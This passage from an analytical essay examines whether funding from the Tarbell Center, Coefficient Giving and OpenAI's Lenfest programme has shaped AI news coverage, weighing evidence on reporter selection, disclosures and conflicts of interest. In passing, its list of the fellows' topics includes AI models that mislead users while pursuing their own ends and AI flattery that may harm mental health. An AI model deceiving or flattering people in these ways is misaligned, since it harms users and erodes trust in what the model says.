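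Transformer lacks that outside check, because Tarbell publishes it. The newsletter had more than 6,000 subscribers in September 2025 and aims to be the leading source on transformative AI for decision-makers in government and industry. *Editorial standards and ethics*, published by Transformer, names Coefficient Giving as the newsletter's primary funder. It says that funders do not help choose stories, review them or influence their content. It also says that the newsletter will disclose the relationship when it covers a funder.

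Transformer also claims editorial independence from Tarbell, although the two are part of the same organisation and Transformer's editor works for Tarbell. Many newspapers have a similar rule to keep their owners out of the newsroom, and it can work well. Transformer takes no advertising or sponsorship that could replace Tarbell's money. By contrast, if Tarbell disliked a fellow's article in *The Guardian*, it could at most stop paying for fellows there, and the paper would carry on.

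Transformer's editorial outlook is also close to its funder's. Its stated core view is that society may be on the cusp of transformative AI, which could pose risks to society as a whole, and it says it covers AI "through that lens". Beyond that, it promises a range of opinions and says it is deeply uncertain about what will happen. As with Kurzgesagt, the funder has little need to interfere. Transformer states its outlook openly, so its readers can at least take it into account, but someone reading a fellow's article elsewhere may never learn what Tarbell believes about AI.

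### The 2026 fund for newsrooms

In September 2025 Tarbell was planning a $500,000 pilot to fund newsrooms directly during 2026. In October 2026 it announced a program twenty times as large. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reported that Tarbell would fund mainstream and independent coverage of AI through the end of 2027. Roush (2026), in *Tarbell Center offers $10M in grants for AI journalism*, reported that $10 million is the minimum. The money can pay for reporting teams and investigative units at existing outlets, or for new ventures.

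The first two grants were $250,000 to the Power and Influence team at NPR, the American public radio network, and $480,000 to *Machine Gods*, a video show by the technology journalists Casey Newton and Kevin Roose in partnership with NPR. Tarbell's priorities include coverage of leading AI companies, their lobbying and campaign spending, AI incidents, and AI's effects on work. Recipients make all editorial decisions. Later grants will mostly range from $50,000 to $500,000, though Tarbell may give millions to selected projects, according to *Tarbell Center pledges $10 million for AI journalism by end of 2027* (Abu-Fadel, 2026).

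Coefficient Giving was expanding its own AI grants at the same time. Its post *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports that it committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2025, and was on track to exceed $1 billion in 2026. It was also encouraging its strongest grantees to propose bigger plans. The post does not mention Tarbell, but if Manifund's figure of $23.1 million is right, Coefficient Giving has given Tarbell enough to cover the whole pledge.

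The second firewall matters more when grants are larger. A national newspaper that loses its Tarbell fellow loses one reporter, but a new show might struggle to replace $480,000. Roose told Semafor that Tarbell had not interfered in editorial decisions when it worked with Newton's newsletter, Platformer. Platformer was a 2025 fellowship host, so Tarbell's support for it was probably closer to one reporter's stipend of up to $50,000.

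## Evidence on whether the money shaped AI coverage

A funder can influence news coverage in four ways. It can tell reporters what to write. It can pay people who already share its outlook (the selection effect). It can pay for extra reporters on one subject, so that the subject gets more attention whatever they conclude. And recipients who hope for another grant may avoid criticising the funder even if nobody asks them to.

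Direct instructions to reporters would be the easiest kind of influence to prove, because an email or a disgruntled reporter could expose them. No evidence has emerged that Open Philanthropy or Tarbell gave any. Even Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch*, a hostile 2026 commentary that calls Tarbell's programme an influence operation, concedes that no public memo gives reporters orders. The dispute is mostly about selection, the number of reporters and caution towards the funder, which are harder to detect.

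### The NBC News story

In mid-October 2025, NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* reported that OpenAI, in its court battle with Elon Musk, had subpoenaed at least seven nonprofits critical of the company. The nonprofits called the subpoenas overly broad and saw them as intimidation. The reporter was a Tarbell fellow who had joined NBC a month earlier, and one of the groups in the story was the Future of Life Institute.

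That December, Tani reported that OpenAI had complained privately to NBC about who had paid for the story, not about the reporting. OpenAI's representatives pointed out that Tarbell paid the author and that the Future of Life Institute helped fund Tarbell. NBC then quietly added a disclosure to the article. OpenAI declined to discuss the complaint with Semafor.

Cillian Crosson replied that Tarbell never directs "coverage, assignments, or angles", and accused OpenAI of trying to discredit the reporting instead of addressing its findings. Naina Bajekal, who was executive editor of *Time* before joining Coefficient Giving, said the funder had no involvement in coverage decisions. People familiar with the arrangements at Bloomberg, NBC News and Vox Media told Tani that fellows work under the newsroom's own editors, but would not speak on the record. An executive at another outlet that had worked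 with Tarbell thought OpenAI was "looking for a conspiracy, instead of inward".

OpenAI's complaint about disclosure was fair, because readers of a story about pressure on the Future of Life Institute should have known from the start that the institute helped pay for the fellowship. But the episode is poor evidence that a donor shaped the story. The institute supplied 2% or less of Tarbell's recorded income, and NBC's editors had their own reasons to publish a story about a famous company's legal demands on its critics.

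The link to Open Philanthropy is weaker still. It was Tarbell's largest donor, but the complaint was not about its money. It was connected to the institute through Moskovitz and Tuna, who had given the institute $1 million, according to *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (Coacci, 2025). The funding more plausibly influenced coverage by giving NBC an additional reporter to look into AI companies. Without the fellow, the network might have covered the subpoenas later, more briefly or not at all.

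Semafor had hosted a Tarbell fellow earlier in 2025 but ended the agreement after several weeks without publishing any of the fellow's work. This shows that a host can end the arrangement early. Tani disclosed the episode but did not say why Semafor ended the agreement, so it is not evidence of slanted reporting.

### What the fellows wrote

The Washington Examiner, a conservative news outlet, reviewed articles by the 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. The fellows wrote about deepfakes, cheating, leaks of sensitive data, bigotry in AI models, the energy used by data centres, and chatbots that might enable self-harm or eating disorders. The Examiner argued that many of these angles were popular with AI safety advocates in effective altruism.

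It did not publish the number of articles it had read, the share on each topic or the rule it used to classify them. It also had no comparison group, such as other AI reporters at the same outlets, and no baseline for AI coverage in general. The baseline matters because the press in general had become wary of AI by then, which Tani attributes to stories about real-world harms. A review of almost any group of AI reporters in late 2025 might have produced a similar list. Most of the 2025 fellows had also been in their newsrooms for only about three months.

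The topics also don't match the funder's interests well. Cheating, bigotry and energy use concern many critics of AI who ignore catastrophic risk. The closest match on the Examiner's list is reporting on models that mislead users while pursuing their own ends. The Examiner adds that negative headlines attract more readers than positive ones, but this weakens its argument, because it gives every editor a reason to run such stories even without a donor.

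The *Examiner* acknowledged that "a handful" of the fellows' stories described positive uses of AI. The fellow at the *South China Morning Post*, for example, wrote about a Chinese technology firm that had used AI to make its research more efficient, and a few days later about a study suggesting that flattery by AI models could harm mental health. The *Examiner* counted the second story against the fellow, though most editors would want a reporter to cover both. Tani credits fellows with newsworthy scoops and says that some of their work was positive about AI or critical of both OpenAI and Anthropic. These stories show that the fellows' coverage was not uniform, but neither article counts them, so the coverage could still have been slanted overall.

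The most detailed testimony on accuracy comes from Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher whom several fellows had interviewed. He wrote in a review, reproduced in Manifund's entry on the Tarbell Center, that fellows often had less experience than their senior colleagues but asked better questions and made far fewer factual errors. He said they had read the paper they were asking about and pressed for its limitations. He stressed that "better" did not mean that they shared his opinions.

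Hobbhahn wrote this to explain why he was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell through Manifund. He also works in the field that Tarbell wants reporters to understand, and sources tend to like journalists who take their work seriously. Still, his claims about preparation and errors are specific enough for an outsider to check. They have no bearing on the charge of influence, because a reporter can get every fact right and still cover only the subjects a donor cares about.

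A proper test would compare fellows' articles with those of other AI reporters at the same outlets in the same months. Readers who did not know which reporters were fellows would classify the articles by subject, tone and company, using published rules. Comparing each outlet's AI coverage before and after the fellow arrived would also help.

### Choosing reporters and adding them

Stephen Downes, a Canadian writer on education and technology, argued in a short comment on the Semafor story that even if Tarbell keeps a firewall between its donors and its fellows' articles, it "has already exercised its influence through the selection of fellowship winners".

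Dossier applies the same argument to Tarbell's grants for individual stories, which it says average more than $7,600 per article. A panel of judges scores the applications, and Tarbell's staff decide when the judges disagree. Staff do not see the story before publication, and the article names Tarbell as a funder. Dossier argues that these safeguards come too late, because choosing which pitches to fund is already an editorial power. It also says the published criteria steer applicants towards stories about dangerous AI capabilities and misconduct by companies.

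The argument is sound but incomplete. Selection changes coverage only if the chosen reporters write something that nobody would have written otherwise, or something different from what other reporters would have written if chosen instead. Some grants probably pay for stories a newsroom would have run anyway. The scale is also modest. At Dossier's average per article, the $350,000 Tarbell planned to give out in 2025 would have paid for about 46 articles.

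Open Philanthropy is also several steps away from any story, and its preferences may have less influence at each step. They still have some influence, because the newsrooms can only choose from people Tarbell has already approved.

The best evidence of ideological selection is still Tarbell's 2025 notice seeking applicants who were concerned about AI risk. The articles are less useful evidence. People who worry about AI are more likely to study it, and studying it may also lead to worry, so selecting fellows only for their knowledge could still produce a group with similar interests. Comparing successful applicants with finalists who narrowly missed out would help show whether Tarbell selected for concern or for knowledge, but only Tarbell has the records.

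The evidence is strongest that the money shaped coverage by adding reporters. Tarbell paid the salaries of sixteen people to report on AI in 2025, which very likely produced more AI stories, though how many more is uncertain. A newspaper that would have hired an AI reporter anyway can spend the saved salary on another subject, in which case the fellowship mainly subsidises the newspaper. But Tarbell told donors that newsrooms would neglect AI without help. If that was right, its money increased AI coverage, which was its stated aim.

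More coverage can also mean more critical coverage, even if every reporter is fair. Reporters with months to spend on one industry will find out things its companies would prefer to keep quiet. OpenAI therefore had reason to dislike the fellowship whatever the fellows believed about AI. But readers lose something if the extra attention to AI displaces coverage of other subjects, and no similar donor is paying for reporters to cover those.

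### The Anthropic stake

By 2026 critics were paying more attention to a possible financial motive. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, a leading AI company and a rival of OpenAI. Dossier calls him a major shareholder and argues that Anthropic wants regulation that would keep competitors out, and that alarming coverage therefore serves its interests. *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026), published in the Washington Examiner in September 2026, made a broader charge about groups that warn of AI's harms.

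The ownership is more complicated than Dossier suggests. A spokesman for Moskovitz and Tuna told the *New York Times* that they had moved the stake into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it, but he would not name the nonprofit. The *Times* published the article on 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic went public, and Jacobine (2026) excerpts it at length in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Coacci had valued the stake at $500 million a year earlier, and the *Times* expected it to be worth billions.

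The couple's transfer of shares to a nonprofit largely rebuts the charge that they funded journalism to enrich themselves, but only for grants made afterward. Open Philanthropy made its first two grants to Tarbell, and nearly all its payments to magazines and video makers, before the transfer. A conflict of interest also remains, because a higher share price gives the nonprofit more to spend on causes the couple supports. As long as the nonprofit's name is secret, outsiders cannot find out whether those causes include media about AI.

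It is less clear which coverage would raise the stake's value. Stories about misconduct at OpenAI could help Anthropic as a competitor. Stories that led governments to slow AI development would probably hurt it, unless the rules fell mainly on its rivals. In a statement for the *Times* article that Jacobine excerpts, Moskovitz said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and called on Anthropic and other leading companies to slow down. Major investors rarely say this on the day a company's shares go on sale, and the statement is evidence against profit being the main motive. If the stake did shape coverage, fellows should be gentler with Anthropic than with OpenAI. The only published evidence on this is weak. Tani observed that some fellows had criticised both companies.

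Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, responded to the wider charge in an interview (Smith, 2026, *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*). "We're definitely not the Anthropic Foundation," he said, and he said his organisation did not have the same personal stakes as others in the rivalry between Anthropic and OpenAI. But Smith describes Coefficient Giving as a favourite of Anthropic's executives and expects it to be one of the two main vehicles for new AI fortunes.

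Those future donations could be a larger conflict than Moskovitz's holding. Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, a pledge worth about $37.8 billion at the company's February 2026 valuation, according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*. An organisation that hopes to advise such donors has a reason to stay on good terms with them. Open Philanthropy also has personal ties to Anthropic, as its co-founder Holden Karnofsky works there and is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei.

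Coefficient Giving's *Conflict of Interest Policy* deals with some of this. Staff who investigate grants must list close relationships and financial interests at least once a year, and may have to withdraw from a decision. No employee may trade in companies on a restricted list. But the published summary applies to staff and has no rule about the investments of the donors whose money they distribute, so it would cover a grant investigator who owned Anthropic shares but not the donors' stake that critics object to.

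### Whether recipients criticise the funder

Transformer, Tarbell's newsletter, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, so it should be among the publications most reluctant to offend that funder. Yet its early 2026 article on Anthropic's coming wealth criticised both Anthropic and Coefficient Giving. The article warned that many organisations meant to monitor companies like Anthropic are staffed by people who share a worldview with Anthropic's employees, and that donations from those employees could entrench that view. It also reported an accusation by Holly Elmore, the head of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt to AI development, that Coefficient Giving refused to fund her organisation because Coefficient Giving serves Anthropic's interests.

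The article disclosed that Coefficient Giving was Transformer's primary funder and that another person it quoted had donated to Tarbell. It did not at first disclose a donation from Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to donors that the article named as a likely beneficiary of Anthropic money. The editors added this disclosure on 12 March. The omission was probably an oversight, but it shows how hard it is for a publication to track its conflicts of interest when it covers a small field that also funds it.

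A footnote quotes Tarbell's policy of refusing money from companies that develop frontier AI and from their employees. The policy protects Tarbell from depending directly on Anthropic's staff, but it might not stop their money from arriving through a grantmaker, and Coefficient Giving is seeking donors like them.

The article is good evidence against the strongest version of the charge, that recipients are afraid to criticise the funder at all. It is weaker evidence against a milder version, because Transformer also praised Coefficient Giving for admitting its outsized influence on AI safety research, and an editor can publish one critical story while passing over several others.

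Funding can also reduce the number of independent critics without anyone feeling threatened. When Tani asked a leading thinker on the ethics of nonprofit media about the fellowship, the person properly declined to comment because of ties to one of the organisations involved. But if the same few funders support newsrooms, researchers and ethics experts, fewer people can independently judge the arrangement.

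### OpenAI's money for newsrooms

OpenAI pays for newsroom fellowships too. In October 2024, it and Microsoft launched a $10 million programme with the Lenfest Institute, a nonprofit that supports local news. Nieman Lab reported that each company promised $2.5 million in cash and the same amount in credits for its own AI services. OpenAI added another $10 million in September 2026, half of it in credits (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *OpenAI adds another $10 million to Lenfest AI fellowships*). That brings its commitment to about $15 million, less than the $23.1 million Coefficient Giving has given the Tarbell Center, if Manifund's entry on Tarbell is right.

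The Lenfest fellows build AI tools instead of reporting on AI companies. By September 2026 the programme had placed full-time engineers in 11 American news organisations for two years each. A fellow at *The Philadelphia Inquirer* made a chatbot that searches the newspaper's archives, and two other newsrooms later adapted the tool. *The Seattle Times* planned to use AI to help sell advertising. Lenfest will not fund newsrooms that want AI mainly to replace human reporting and writing, and OpenAI does not get direct access to the participants' archives.

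The Lenfest money does not pay for more AI reporters, so it should have little direct effect on the number of stories. The greater risk is that newsrooms become cautious about covering their funders. A Lenfest newsroom may be covering the company that supplies its engineer's salary and computing credits, and all 11 participants can apply for another round. Abu-Fadel relates that the *Inquirer*'s technology chief told Nieman Lab he would much rather use the credits than his own money. Tarbell avoids this conflict by refusing money from AI developers, but its fellows do the reporting, so a donor's outlook could matter more there.

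In *The Complicated Relationship Between Journalism Funding and Tech* (2026), the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that itself supports reporting on AI, writes that technology companies' earlier programmes to support news were often concentrated in regions where the companies faced the most regulatory pressure. It adds that AI companies now also want publishers' articles as training data. It also notes that the *Washington Post*, owned by Amazon's largest shareholder, Jeff Bezos, published editorials and guest columns in favour of building data centres, often without clearly disclosing his interest in them.
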